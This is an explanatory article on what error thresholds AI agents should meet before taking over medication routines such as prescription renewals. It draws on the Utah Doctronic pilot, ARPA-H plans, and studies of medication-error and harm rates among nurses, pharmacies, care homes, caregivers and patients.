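# How reliable must an AI agent be before it takes over medicines and other health routines?

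## What does it mean to give an AI agent custody of a health routine?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions, such as sending an order or changing a record. In 2026, such agents began to take over health routines. These are recurring tasks whose failure can injure someone, such as giving daily medicines, renewing a prescription or adjusting insulin. An agent has custody of a routine when it carries out the routine without a person approving each step. Medicines are the best-documented case because hospitals have counted medication errors for decades.

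An invented patient, a woman of 74, has high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and rheumatoid arthritis. She takes lisinopril every morning for her blood pressure and atorvastatin every night for her cholesterol. Twice a day she takes metformin for the diabetes and apixaban, an anticoagulant, to prevent the clots that an irregular heartbeat can cause. On Mondays she takes methotrexate for the arthritis, which can kill if taken daily instead of weekly. She takes 43 doses a week in total. The five prescriptions run out on different dates, and every few months a blood test may show that a dose has to change.

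### From reminding to acting alone

A reminder app rings at eight o'clock and leaves everything else to the patient. If she asks an advising system whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, it warns her that combining it with her apixaban makes bleeding more likely, and she decides. An agent that acts with approval notices that her lisinopril runs out on Friday, prepares the renewal and waits for a doctor to approve it. An agent that acts alone sends the renewal, and the doctor finds out afterwards or not at all. She may take the same tablets in all four cases, but with each step fewer people can catch a mistake before it affects her.

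The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes American doctors use for billing, splits autonomous software into three levels in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. At Level I, the software recommends a treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it. At Level II, a clinician gets a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the treatment itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Custody begins at Level II because, although a clinician can still stop an order, it goes out if they are too busy to read the alert.

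How much custody an agent has is separate from how capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple task. They rank agents from least to most autonomous by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The technology itself doesn't stop a company from giving custody to an agent that makes too many mistakes, so someone has to set the limit.

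User preference is a poor guide to that limit. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a home medication system that differed only in who had control. One asked the user to confirm before it recorded a dose, another recorded the dose and offered an undo button, and the third recorded it without asking. The 53 participants found the fully automatic version the least interruptive, but rated it lower on trust, autonomy, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. These ratings reflect comfort, because the study did not test whether the system was right. The paper suggests explicit confirmation for rare actions with serious consequences, and an immediate undo or review for frequent ones. A user can undo a log entry but not a swallowed methotrexate tablet, so for some steps the only useful check comes before the act.

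Most medical agents still wait for approval. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) found mostly "tightly bounded assistance" in its interviews, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that no current system runs an entire clinical workflow with minimal oversight. Custody of one narrow routine demands much less, and the first attempts have been of this kind.

### Where a medicine can go wrong

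Medication use has five stages. A clinician prescribes the drug and dose, someone transcribes the order into a chart or pharmacy system, and a pharmacy dispenses the medicine. The patient or someone else then administers it, and someone monitors whether it works and whether it causes harm.

AI agents have entered medicine routines at the prescribing step. In Utah, the AI service Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs under a state pilot. Mello (2026) writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot will soon be among the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. Mello also distinguishes refills, which a pharmacist can dispense, from renewals, which generally require a licensed prescriber, a difference patients rarely notice. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every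 Doctronic order in July 2026, though the company expected to drop that step soon. By October the state had four such pilots, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

A more ambitious programme covers both prescribing and monitoring. In its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US federal funder, set out plans for an agent that would read health records and data from wearable sensors and change existing prescriptions for conditions such as heart failure and high blood pressure. ARPA-H has since picked three teams to build the agent and a fourth, at Stanford, to build another agent that supervises it. At the administering stage, home systems like You and Zhou's recognise a pill and log it, but a person still takes it.

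Prescribing is a risky place to start. It accounts for 39% of medication errors but between 56% and 71% of preventable injuries, according to figures collected in *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*. On some counts, more errors occur when medicines are administered. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020) estimated the number of errors in England in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, and Hospital Pharmacy Europe's breakdown of their estimate attributes 54.4% to administration and 21.3% to prescribing. The two sets of figures come from different settings and aren't directly comparable. Still, a prescribing error is repeated at every dose until somebody notices, whereas a nurse's error usually affects only one dose.

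Renewing a prescription also involves some monitoring. A doctor who renews lisinopril can look at the patient's last blood pressure readings or take a new one. Drug Topics (2026) quoted the objection that Doctronic's agent, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure blood pressure. An agent can therefore act correctly on all the information it was given and still renew a drug that has stopped working.

### What counts as an error

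*Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* gives the Council of Europe's definition of a medication error as any preventable event that may lead to wrong use of a medicine or to harm while a professional or the patient controls the medicine. An adverse drug event is an actual injury during drug treatment, and it can happen without any error. If the woman takes a double dose of apixaban and bleeds, that is both an error and a preventable adverse drug event. If she takes the double dose and nothing happens, it is a potential adverse drug event, meaning an error that could have injured her. If she gets an unforeseeable rash from a correct first dose, that is an adverse drug event but not an error.

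Researchers calculate an error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error, meaning single doses or decisions that could go wrong. For doses, the usual count is every dose ordered plus any dose given without an order, so a forgotten tablet is still counted. Some studies divide by "doses observed" instead. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* sought clarification on 23 studies that seemed to do this. Researchers from nine replied that they had used opportunities for error, those from five confirmed that they had used doses observed, and the remaining nine were never clarified.

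Timing errors, meaning correct doses given outside the permitted time window, distort the figures most. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, a pharmacist followed 28 nurses on four wards in Paris and recorded errors in 415 of 1,501 opportunities for error, or 27.6%. Of those 415, 312 involved the wrong time, and only ten of the 312 had another error as well. Without timing errors, the count falls to 113, or 7.5% of opportunities.

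The width of the timing window matters as much. *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors* counted a heart tablet due at 7 am and given at 8:27 as a timing error, and by that standard 64.4% of doses had errors before the scanner was introduced. The hospital's policy allowed two hours either way, and only about 9% of the same doses fell outside that window. Judged by the first figure, an agent that dispensed exactly on time would seem a huge improvement, but it would have prevented very little injury.

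### How bad an error is

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body, has a standard scale for severity. Its index (NCC MERP, 2022) has nine categories, A to I, and defines harm broadly, as impairment of the body or mind, or pain. The council groups the categories into four bands, shown here with invented examples from the woman's week.

| Band | Categories | Example |
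|---|---|---|
| No error | A: circumstances that could cause one | Two strengths of methotrexate stand side by side in near-identical boxes |
| Error, no harm | B to D | She misses one atorvastatin tablet and nothing follows (C) |
| Error, harm | E to H | A double dose of apixaban causes a bleed that puts her in hospital (F) |
| Error, death | I | Someone enters the weekly methotrexate as daily, and she dies |

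The index grades errors by their outcome, which depends partly on luck. The same double dose of apixaban is category C if it does her no harm and category I if it causes a fatal brain bleed. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know what harm its errors could cause, including the errors that happened to cause none. For that purpose, a serious error is one that could cause lasting injury, hospital admission or death (category F or above).

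### Approving too much, escalating too much, and doing nothing

An agent with custody of renewals can make a wrongful approval, going ahead when it should have stopped or asked a person. It can also make a needless escalation, passing a case to a person when it could safely have gone ahead. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other.

Suppose an AI agent receives 1,000 prescription renewal requests, 50 of which should not be approved because, for example, the patient's kidneys have weakened or a new drug interacts with the old one. The agent scores each request for risk, escalates those above a cut-off and approves the rest. With a cautious cut-off, it catches 45 of the 50 unsafe requests, wrongly approves the other five, and needlessly escalates 190 of the 950 safe ones. With a looser cut-off, it catches 30 unsafe requests, wrongly approves 20, and needlessly escalates 20 safe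 ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, because some safe and unsafe requests look alike to the agent. For example, two patients can give identical answers to its questions when only one has normal blood pressure. A blood pressure reading would distinguish them, which could reduce both kinds of mistake.

An agent that approved all 1,000 requests would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 that should have been denied. A single accuracy figure hides this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly calls for separate figures on how often physicians agree with the agent's approvals and with its denials.

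Escalation can endanger patients because they have to wait. Medical Economics (2026) quoted the example of someone whose blood pressure tablets run out three weeks before the next available appointment, and whose missed doses make a stroke or heart attack more likely. Escalation is also common. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made to Doctronic between January and September 2026. The data don't show how many of the others it could have completed safely.

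Another failure is silent omission, in which the agent does nothing and nobody notices. The apixaban prescription lapses on Thursday, the agent fails to start the renewal, no alert goes to the doctor, and the woman assumes that someone is handling it. Requiring human approval does not prevent this, because the doctor has no order to review. A false record can also hide an omission. You and Zhou warn that a system may mistake access to a medicine for swallowing it, so that an opened pillbox is logged as a dose taken. ARPA-H's plan does ask the supervisory agent to assess risk "from action or inaction".

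Counting omissions requires comparing what happened with a list of what should have happened. An error rate calculated only over the actions the agent took leaves out every omission.

### The parts of a threshold

A reliability threshold is the highest error rate at which an agent may take custody. A meaningful threshold specifies the kind of error, the rate, its denominator, the confidence with which the evidence must show that rate, and the person or tool the agent would replace, as the comparator.

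ARPA-H's targets are a "serious error rate" below 5% in the first phase of development and below 3% in the next. These targets help decide which teams continue, and authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration comes later, so they need not be as rigorous as licensing requirements. But ARPA-H's table doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of. The woman takes about 2,236 doses a year, so if the rate is per dose, 3% would mean about 67 serious errors a year. If it is per prescribing decision and she needs one a month, 3% would mean a serious error roughly every three years. If it is per patient per year, it would mean one about every 33 years.

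The table gives no confidence level either. If an agent handles 100 cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3%. ARPA-H does set a comparison for diagnosis and treatment, where the agent must do no worse than cardiologists. That is a fair test for an agent that changes heart medicines. For the 43 doses in the woman's kitchen, the agent would replace her memory, a pillbox and perhaps a daughter's Sunday checks. Errors under that arrangement would have to be counted in the same way as the agent's.

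A complete threshold for her renewals might require the agent to make fewer than one serious wrongful approval per 10,000 renewal decisions, shown with 95% confidence, and to have a rate no higher than that of the physicians who now handle the same requests. The 10,000 is a placeholder. Silent omissions would need a separate limit, measured as a share of all renewals that fell due.

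## How often do people get medicines wrong?

Researchers who watch nurses and care workers give medicines find something wrong with roughly one dose in ten. If bad timing counts as an error, hospitals get nearly one dose in five wrong. Pharmacies make mistakes in one or two prescriptions out of a hundred, and parents measuring liquid medicines make them far more often. The evidence is weakest for adults who manage their own tablets, even though that is the job a home agent would take over.

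### Hospital wards

The best hospital figures come from direct observation. A researcher follows a nurse on a drug round, writes down what each patient receives and compares it with the order. *Prevalence and nature of medication administration errors in health care settings* (Keers, Williams and Cooke, 2013) reviewed studies of this kind and estimated that hospitals give nearly one dose in five incorrectly, mostly at the wrong time. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* excluded timing errors and found a median error rate of 10.5% of opportunities for error. The middle half of its studies found rates between 7.3% and 21.7%, so the 7.5% on the Paris wards is near the bottom of that range.

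Timing errors make an even bigger difference in Latin American hospitals. *Drug administration errors in Latin America* found a median error rate of 32% with timing errors and 9.7% without them. Rates vary a lot between hospitals, but without timing errors, the typical rate in both reviews is about one dose in ten.

*Prevalence of medication administration errors in hospitalized adults* (2023) tried to combine 33 studies into one figure, but their results varied far more than chance would explain. The researchers then split the studies into those above and below the average error rate. Where each dose counted simply as right or wrong, the lower group averaged 15% and the higher group 26%. Where one dose could contribute several errors, the averages were 10% and 28%. Sorting studies by their results makes those in each group look alike, so the grouping is weaker evidence than it appears. The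 groups also used different denominators, which is more informative.

Medication error rates are higher for children. In *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined 61 studies from 29 countries and found errors in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administrations. Staff often have to calculate a child's dose and prepare it from an adult product, and either step can go wrong. But the 32% comes from only 15 studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 44%. For high-income countries alone, the figure is 23%. The review also combined studies that observed staff directly with studies that checked records and databases. One North American study found errors in 3% of 238,540 administrations, while two from Australia and New Zealand found them in 37% of 10,274. Differences in nursing are unlikely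 to explain all of this twelvefold gap.

Wards also give drugs that few people take at home, such as intravenous ones. In four studies of children, Chen and colleagues found that the odds of an error were almost seven times higher for intravenous drugs than for oral ones. An agent that manages tablets at home has an easier job, so matching a ward's 10% error rate would not be impressive.

### Prescribers

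Doctronic's agent takes over work from prescribers, whose errors are harder to count because a reviewer has to judge the decision as well as read the order. *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues, 2025) covers 73 studies. In one of them, Nanji and colleagues (2011) checked 3,850 electronic prescriptions in the United States and found errors in 452, or 11.7%. About a third of the errors were potential adverse drug events, or roughly four per 100 prescriptions. The error rate ranged from 5.1% to 37.5% depending on the prescribing software. Most errors were missing information, typically how long to take the drug.

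Other outpatient figures vary widely. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a review of 24 studies, found prescribing errors in anywhere from 0% to 91% of medicines prescribed. It also reports that researchers in family medicine clinics found 156 prescriptions with clinically important errors among 2,000 patients.

Software that fills in every field would remove many of these errors, even if it were no better at judging whether a patient should still be taking the drug. A fair baseline for renewals would count how often doctors renew a medicine they should have stopped or changed. The figures above don't separate those cases from missing durations and bad abbreviations.

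### Pharmacies

*Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* pooled studies from community, hospital and other pharmacies and found an error rate of 1.6% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 2.1%). The studies varied enormously, as do those of hospital wards, but the best-known American observation study found almost the same rate.

For that study, Flynn, Dorris and colleagues (2002) sent observers to 50 pharmacies in six cities. The observers compared each new prescription with the contents and label of what the pharmacy had prepared, and had a pharmacist correct any error before the patient received it. In preliminary results, they found 91 errors that the staff had missed in 5,784 prescriptions, a rate of 1.57%. More than half were labelling errors. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory gives the final count as 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, a slightly higher rate of 1.7%. At that rate, a pharmacy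 that fills 250 prescriptions a day would make about four errors daily.

Flynn and colleagues also recorded 74 mistakes that staff caught and corrected themselves. The pharmacies' own checks therefore missed 91 of the 165 mistakes, or 55%. Staff caught 55% of mistakes where they had bins to keep each patient's prescriptions together and 35% where they didn't. The overall share missed is probably too high, because some prescriptions were already waiting for collection when the observer arrived. The observer could find errors still in those prescriptions but couldn't see the ones staff had already fixed.

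Pharmacies look much more accurate in their own logs. El Hajj and colleagues summarise a British study by Ashcroft and colleagues (2005), in which staff at 35 pharmacies reported 280 mistakes caught in time and 50 that got through. By that count, the checks missed only 15% of mistakes, but staff can't log errors that nobody notices. Including the mistakes caught in time, staff reported 26 incidents per 10,000 items. When Franklin and O'Grady (2007) compared 2,859 dispensed items with their prescriptions at 11 British pharmacies, they found 95 errors, or 332 per 10,000.

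The error rate was much higher in a 2009 study from the same review. Trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers took 100 prescriptions to American pharmacies, which departed from the doctor's written order in 22 of them, though only three of these errors could have caused harm. Flynn's observers worked openly in pharmacies that had agreed to take part, and such pharmacies may have expected to do well. The 1.6% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for an ordinary pharmacy. It is also old, since Flynn's observers finished in April 2001. APHA's *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2024), a policy statement on American outpatient pharmacies, still describes data on their error rates as limited.

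### Care homes

*Care homes' use of medicines study* (Barber, Alldred and colleagues, 2009) followed medicines through every stage in 55 English care homes. The 256 residents averaged 85 years old and eight medicines each. Pharmacists reviewed their records and compared the dispensed medicines with the prescriptions, and researchers watched two drug rounds per resident.

Staff made errors in 116 of 1,380 opportunities, or 8.4%. Nearly half of the errors were omissions and about a fifth were wrong doses. Errors seemed more common among residents without nursing care, but the difference could be due to chance. Staff described interrupted rounds, medicines they couldn't find and residents who had wandered off. An agent might keep track of who needs which medicine despite these problems, but someone would still have to find the resident and hand over the tablet.

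The other stages were no better. Barber and colleagues found errors in 8.3% of medicines prescribed and 9.8% of items dispensed, although most of the dispensing errors concerned labels and only 2.3% of items had the wrong contents. Monitoring had the highest error rate, with errors in 32 of the 218 prescribed medicines that needed it (14.7%). In nine out of ten of these cases, nobody had requested the monitoring. Three-quarters of the monitoring errors occurred in one of the three areas studied, so the national rate could be quite different. Even so, software with a calendar ought to prevent omissions such as a forgotten blood test. The interviews also showed that no one took responsibility for the whole system. Giving an AI agent custody could either solve that problem or make it worse.

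Many homes give medicines from organisers that someone has filled in advance, like the 74-year-old woman's pillbox. *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices* describes an audit that found errors in 4.3% of 6,972 organisers filled by nurses for residents of 42 aged-care facilities. A third of those errors were missing medicines. In a smaller study, researchers watched pharmacy staff fill 190 organisers and recorded errors in 44.7%, compared with 5.7% when staff reported their own. The researchers used a stricter definition of error, and staff may have made more mistakes because they were being watched. All these rates are per organiser, and one wrong tablet is enough for an organiser to count as wrong, so the rate per dose would be lower.

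### Parents and other relatives

*Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting* (Parand, Garfield and colleagues, 2016) is the main review of medication errors by caregivers in private homes. It counts any difference between the medicine prescribed and the medicine given as an error. Studies that measured errors as a share of medicines found rates from 1.9% to 33%. Of the 36 papers in the review, 33 concern children, mostly given their medicine by their mothers, and 25 relied at least partly on caregivers' own reports. The review's search ended in September 2013.

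Parents make mistakes even with frightening drugs. Those giving chemotherapy at home made errors with 7% of medicines. Errors were much more common with paracetamol. In six studies, more than half of the parents gave an incorrect dose or more than half of the children received one. Failing to give a medicine can also be dangerous, and parents of children with epilepsy did not give emergency diazepam in 20 of the 33 cases where guidelines called for it. In a study of calls to an Australian poisons centre, 89 of 491 cases involved two caregivers who had each given the child a dose because neither knew about the other's. A shared record could prevent these double doses, with or without an agent.

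The most careful experiments are on liquid medicines. In one trial included in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, Yin and colleagues observed caregivers measuring doses and counted any dose more than 20% off as an error. With daily medicines, 47.8% of caregivers in the control group made an error, compared with 5.4% of those who received picture-based instructions and explained the dose back to the person teaching them. For medicines given as needed, the error rates were 40.0% and 15.6%.

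These are percentages of caregivers, so they don't mean that parents get 47.8% of all doses wrong. The 20% cut-off is also a choice. *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children* notes that there is no standard, clinically meaningful definition of a dosing error. Researchers in that trial asked caregivers to photograph the filled syringe and measured how far each dose was from the prescription.

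In an experiment by McMahon and colleagues (1997), one of those Parand and colleagues reviewed, 37% of parents who received a prescription and spoken instructions for a liquid antibiotic measured the right dose. A syringe and a demonstration raised that to 83%. When the syringe also had a line drawn at the correct dose, every parent got it right. The study had only 90 caregivers, and they measured the doses in a clinic, so parents may do worse at home in the middle of the night. Still, the results suggest that an agent should be compared with parents who have a marked syringe, because comparing it with parents using a kitchen spoon would be too generous to the agent.

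Very little of this research covers relatives who look after adults. Parand and colleagues found two papers that focused on them, both interview studies that give no error rate. A more recent survey of informal caregivers, *Enhancing safe medication use in home care*, found that 57.8% admitted at least one medication error in the past year. They reported an average of 13.5 errors each, though some reported far more than others.

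The survey did not record the number of doses. If a daughter gave all of the 74-year-old's 2,236 doses a year and made 13.5 errors, her error rate would be 0.6%, less than a tenth of the rate Barber and colleagues observed among care-home staff. The surveyed caregivers may have handled far fewer medicines, and they probably also forgot errors or never knew about them.

### Patients on their own

When the woman forgets her evening apixaban, usually no one sees it happen. Of the 24 studies in the outpatient review that put prescribing errors at 0% to 91%, only five reported any administration errors. Four of those measured the share of patients with an error, which ranged from 0% to 39.2%. These figures don't give the chance that a particular dose will go wrong, because a patient who takes one tablet late and a patient who misses half of them could both count as one patient with an error.

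There is more research on adherence, meaning how closely patients follow their prescriptions, but much of it has the same defect because it classifies people as adherent or non-adherent. It also includes people who stop a drug on purpose, for instance because it makes them dizzy. Reminding such a patient more efficiently wouldn't correct an error, and an agent might help more by reporting the dizziness to the doctor.

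Barber and colleagues thought that the care homes' 8.4% error rate was probably better than residents would have managed in their own homes. That is plausible for frail people with an average age of 85, many with some cognitive impairment, but less obviously true of a capable 74-year-old who fills her pillbox every Sunday. At the care-home rate, she would get three or four of her 43 weekly doses wrong.

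### The baseline

| Setting | Who acts | Error rate | What the rate counts | How researchers found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | Mostly nurses | 10.5% (median) | Opportunities for error, without timing errors | Direct observation (*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*) |
| Children's hospital care | Mostly nurses | 32% | Administrations with at least one error | Observation, records and databases (Chen and colleagues) |
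| Outpatient prescribing, US | Doctors and other prescribers | 11.7% | Electronic prescriptions with an error | Review of prescriptions (Nanji and colleagues, in El Hajj and colleagues) |
| Pharmacy, US | Pharmacy staff | 1.6% | Prescriptions, after the staff's own checks | Observers inspected filled prescriptions (Flynn and colleagues) |
| Care home, England | Care workers and nurses | 8.4% | Opportunities for error | Observation of two drug rounds per resident (Barber and colleagues) |
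| Home, mostly children | Mostly parents | 1.9–33% | Medicines given | Mixed, including self-report (Parand and colleagues) |
| Home, children's daily liquid medicines | Parents and other caregivers | 47.8% | Caregivers more than 20% off the dose | Observed measuring, control group of a trial (Yin and colleagues) |
| Home, informal care | Relatives and other informal caregivers | 57.8% | Caregivers admitting an error in the past year | Survey (*Enhancing safe medication use in home care*) |
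| Outpatients | Patients or whoever helps them | 0–39.2% | Patients with an administration error | Four studies (*Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*) |

Although the last two rows cover the right people for judging an agent that manages an older person's daily medicines at home, they don't measure the right thing. The care-home row is the best substitute because the residents are old and take many medicines, and researchers watched the doses being given. However, that figure is from 2009, and in care homes trained staff give out the medicines and the patient often has no say.

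The parents' rows are a fair comparison for an agent that helps with a child's medicine, provided the results for the marked syringe are included. The ward and pharmacy rows don't describe home care, though the pharmacy figure is a reasonable test for an agent that selects and labels medicines. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the 11.7% error rate is too easy a target, since many of those errors are fields left blank, which any electronic form could reject.

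## How often does a mistake cause harm, and what do many medicines change?

Most medication errors injure nobody. Elliott and colleagues estimated that health and care staff in England make 237 million errors a year, of which 72% could do little or no harm. Another 26% could do moderate harm, and 2%, or 4.8 million errors, could do severe harm. They also estimated that avoidable drug injuries directly cause 712 deaths a year, about one for every 333,000 errors.

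That ratio is only a rough guide, because the estimates of errors and deaths come from unrelated data, and nobody tracked which patients the errors harmed. Elliott and colleagues estimated the errors by multiplying error rates from small studies by the number of prescriptions and doses in England. They estimated the deaths by starting with hospital patients whom reviewers judged to have suffered an avoidable drug injury, then scaling up to the whole country.

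A better-known figure from the same work, 1,708 deaths, adds 627 deaths directly due to medicines taken outside hospital to 1,081 hospital deaths in which a drug injury was one factor. The 1,081 is based on very few deaths. Davies, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospital In-Patients*, followed 3,695 stays on twelve English wards and found that a drug injury contributed to 14 deaths. Elliott and colleagues treated 6.4% of those as definitely avoidable, which is less than one death. When they also counted injuries that were probably avoidable, the national total rose from 1,708 to about 14,000. Medication errors in England may therefore kill several hundred people a year or many thousands.

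The severity of errors differs sharply between stages. Errors in giving medicines make up 54% of the English total but only 7% of the potentially severe errors. Monitoring errors, such as a missed blood test, make up 7% of the total but 56% of the potentially severe errors. Elliott and colleagues took the severity figures for monitoring from a study of general practices and applied them to care homes as well, so the 56% could be far from the true share. If it is roughly right, most potentially severe errors would remain even if an agent handed over every tablet correctly, although that would eliminate more than half of all errors.

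None of these figures includes mistakes that patients and relatives make at home, such as the 74-year-old woman forgetting to take her apixaban.

*PRN Medicines Optimization and Nurse Education* cites an estimate that preventable harm of any kind affects 6% of patients, with about a quarter of incidents involving medicines. Multiplying these figures suggests that roughly 1.5% of patients suffer preventable harm from a medicine.

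Much of the harm from medicines involves no error. Elliott and colleagues describe a study of people over 65 who had just left hospital. Within eight weeks, medicines had harmed 37% of them, but an error played a part in only 4.6% of that harm. Most of the rest came from side effects of drugs that patients took as intended. An agent that never made a mistake would have prevented little of this harm unless it also noticed the side effects early and told a doctor.

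### Who ends up in hospital

About one emergency visit in thirty is due to a medicine. *Characterization and preventability of adverse drug events* reported a share of 3.4% among 16,963 visits to four Sicilian emergency departments, and *Adverse drug events leading to emergency department visits* reported 3.5% among 59,428 visits to three Korean ones. The share is a little higher among patients admitted to hospital. It was 5.2% in the English study of 18,820 admissions that Elliott and colleagues relied on, and 5.0% of acute medical admissions in *Prevalence of urgent hospitalizations caused by adverse drug reactions*.

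These studies agree well, but a looser definition gives a very different result. *Drug-related emergency department visits* used a tool that counts any visit that was possibly drug-related, and found that 42.0% of 402 patients at a Norwegian hospital met that standard. Half of those patients were 67 or older, which explains some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects how sure the reviewers had to be before they blamed a drug.

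Reviewers are also rarely sure that anyone could have prevented the injury. In Sicily, they judged 12.3% of the drug injuries certainly preventable, 58.4% probably preventable and 29.2% not preventable. In the English admissions study, the figures were 9% definitely avoidable and 63% possibly avoidable. An agent could prevent a tenth of drug-related admissions or most of them, depending largely on how many of the "probably" or "possibly" preventable cases it could stop.

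Older people bear most of the harm. *Risk of Hospitalization Associated with Cardiovascular Medications in the Elderly Italian Population* summarises an estimate by Budnitz and colleagues, based on 5,077 recorded cases, that drug injuries caused 99,628 emergency hospital admissions a year among older Americans between 2007 and 2009. The oldest groups accounted for nearly half of these admissions. The United States had about 39 million people aged 65 and over at the time, so this is roughly one admission a year for every 390 of them.

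An Irish study found a similar rate with a different method. *Adverse drug reactions and associated patient characteristics in older community-dwelling adults* followed 592 people aged 70 and over through their doctors' records for six years. Just over a quarter had at least one drug reaction, and 89% of the reactions were mild. Eight of the 211 reactions led to an emergency admission, or about one a year for every 440 people. Doctors' records leave out reactions that patients never mention, but they are unlikely to leave out an emergency admission.

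At these rates, researchers would expect about one drug-related emergency admission a year among a few hundred older people, even if an agent managing their medicines changed nothing. In a year-long trial of that size, they could not tell from admissions alone whether the agent had made its users safer.

### Which drugs do the damage

A few very common drugs cause much of the harm. In American data from 2004 and 2005, also summarised in the Italian study, three drugs accounted for a third of older people's emergency visits for drug injuries. These included warfarin, an older anticoagulant, which accounted for 17.3% of the visits, and the heart drug digoxin, which accounted for 3.2%. Drugs that experts consider always potentially inappropriate for older people accounted for 3.6%, so avoiding them would prevent few of these visits.

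Bleeding is also prominent in the English data. Anticoagulants, antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen caused over a third of the avoidable admissions. Elliott and colleagues attribute around half of the deaths to gastrointestinal bleeds in one passage and close to 80% in another. They also list diuretics, beta-blockers, and drugs for epilepsy and diabetes as common causes of harm.

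Patients badly need many of these drugs. Warfarin prevents strokes, but slightly too much of it causes bleeding. The American figures predate apixaban, which has replaced warfarin for many patients. Apixaban needs less adjustment but also carries a risk of bleeding.

In the woman's week, 14 of the 43 doses are apixaban and one is methotrexate. The other 28 are lisinopril, atorvastatin and metformin, where a single missed or late tablet usually does little. Suppose one agent gets one atorvastatin tablet wrong each month and another gets one methotrexate tablet wrong. Both have the same error rate per dose, but only the second is likely to kill her.

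Regulators can treat high-risk medicines separately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) recommended in May that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also recommended that the agent ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal of apixaban or two similar drugs, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Doctronic's list of drugs it could renew already excluded injectables, such as insulin, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

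### Why more medicines mean more harm

Polypharmacy, usually defined as taking five or more medicines, is associated with a much higher risk of drug injury. *Prevalence of urgent hospitalizations caused by adverse drug reactions* found that acute medical patients with polypharmacy had 3.3 times the odds of having been admitted because of a drug reaction, compared with those without it.

Some of that extra risk comes from illness, since people with failing hearts and kidneys take more drugs and are also more easily harmed. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, kidney disease and a score of long-term illnesses, the odds ratio fell to 2.7 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5). Illness seems to explain part of the effect, but not most of it. The adjustment is imperfect because the score records heart failure but little about its severity.

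Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show that drugs become more dangerous in combination. Someone who takes eight drugs has four times as many chances of a bad reaction as someone who takes two, even if the drugs never affect one another. *Combinations of medicines in patients with polypharmacy aged 65–100 in primary care* (Fahmi, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a drug-related or emergency admission also varied widely from one combination to another. An agent that escalated every patient with ten medicines and none with four would send doctors many of the wrong cases.

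Interactions are the most obvious way extra drugs add risk. With *n* drugs, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the woman's five drugs make ten pairs, and ten drugs would make 45. Most pairs are harmless, but one new drug can create several dangerous ones. If she buys ibuprofen for her knee, she adds five pairs, and at least three of them could harm her. Besides the bleeding risk with apixaban, ibuprofen can raise the level of methotrexate in her blood, and it works against lisinopril while putting extra strain on her kidneys. Ibuprofen bought without a prescription won't appear in her pharmacy record, so the agent has to ask her about it.

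The kidneys remove metformin, methotrexate, lisinopril and part of the apixaban from the body, so all four drugs can build up as kidney function falls with age, even if the doses stay the same. She could take every tablet as prescribed and still effectively receive an overdose of each. Only a blood test would reveal this, which is one reason missed monitoring is dangerous.

In *Predictors of hospital-acquired adverse drug reactions*, 48.9% of 523 older patients in Uganda had a drug reaction during their hospital stay. Patients who took many medicines, took drugs that interact or had kidney disease were more likely to have one. These problems often occur together, so the simple comparisons can't show how much each contributes.

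A patient with several prescribers may also have several versions of her medicine list. A rheumatologist manages the woman's methotrexate, a cardiologist her apixaban and a family doctor the rest. According to the Utah office's memorandum, a pharmacy record may still list a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug or changed its dose. Errors are also common at hospital discharge in England, where Elliott and colleagues used an error rate of 20.8% per discharge prescription, taken from a study of mental health hospitals. An agent that renews whatever the pharmacy last dispensed would repeat these mistakes.

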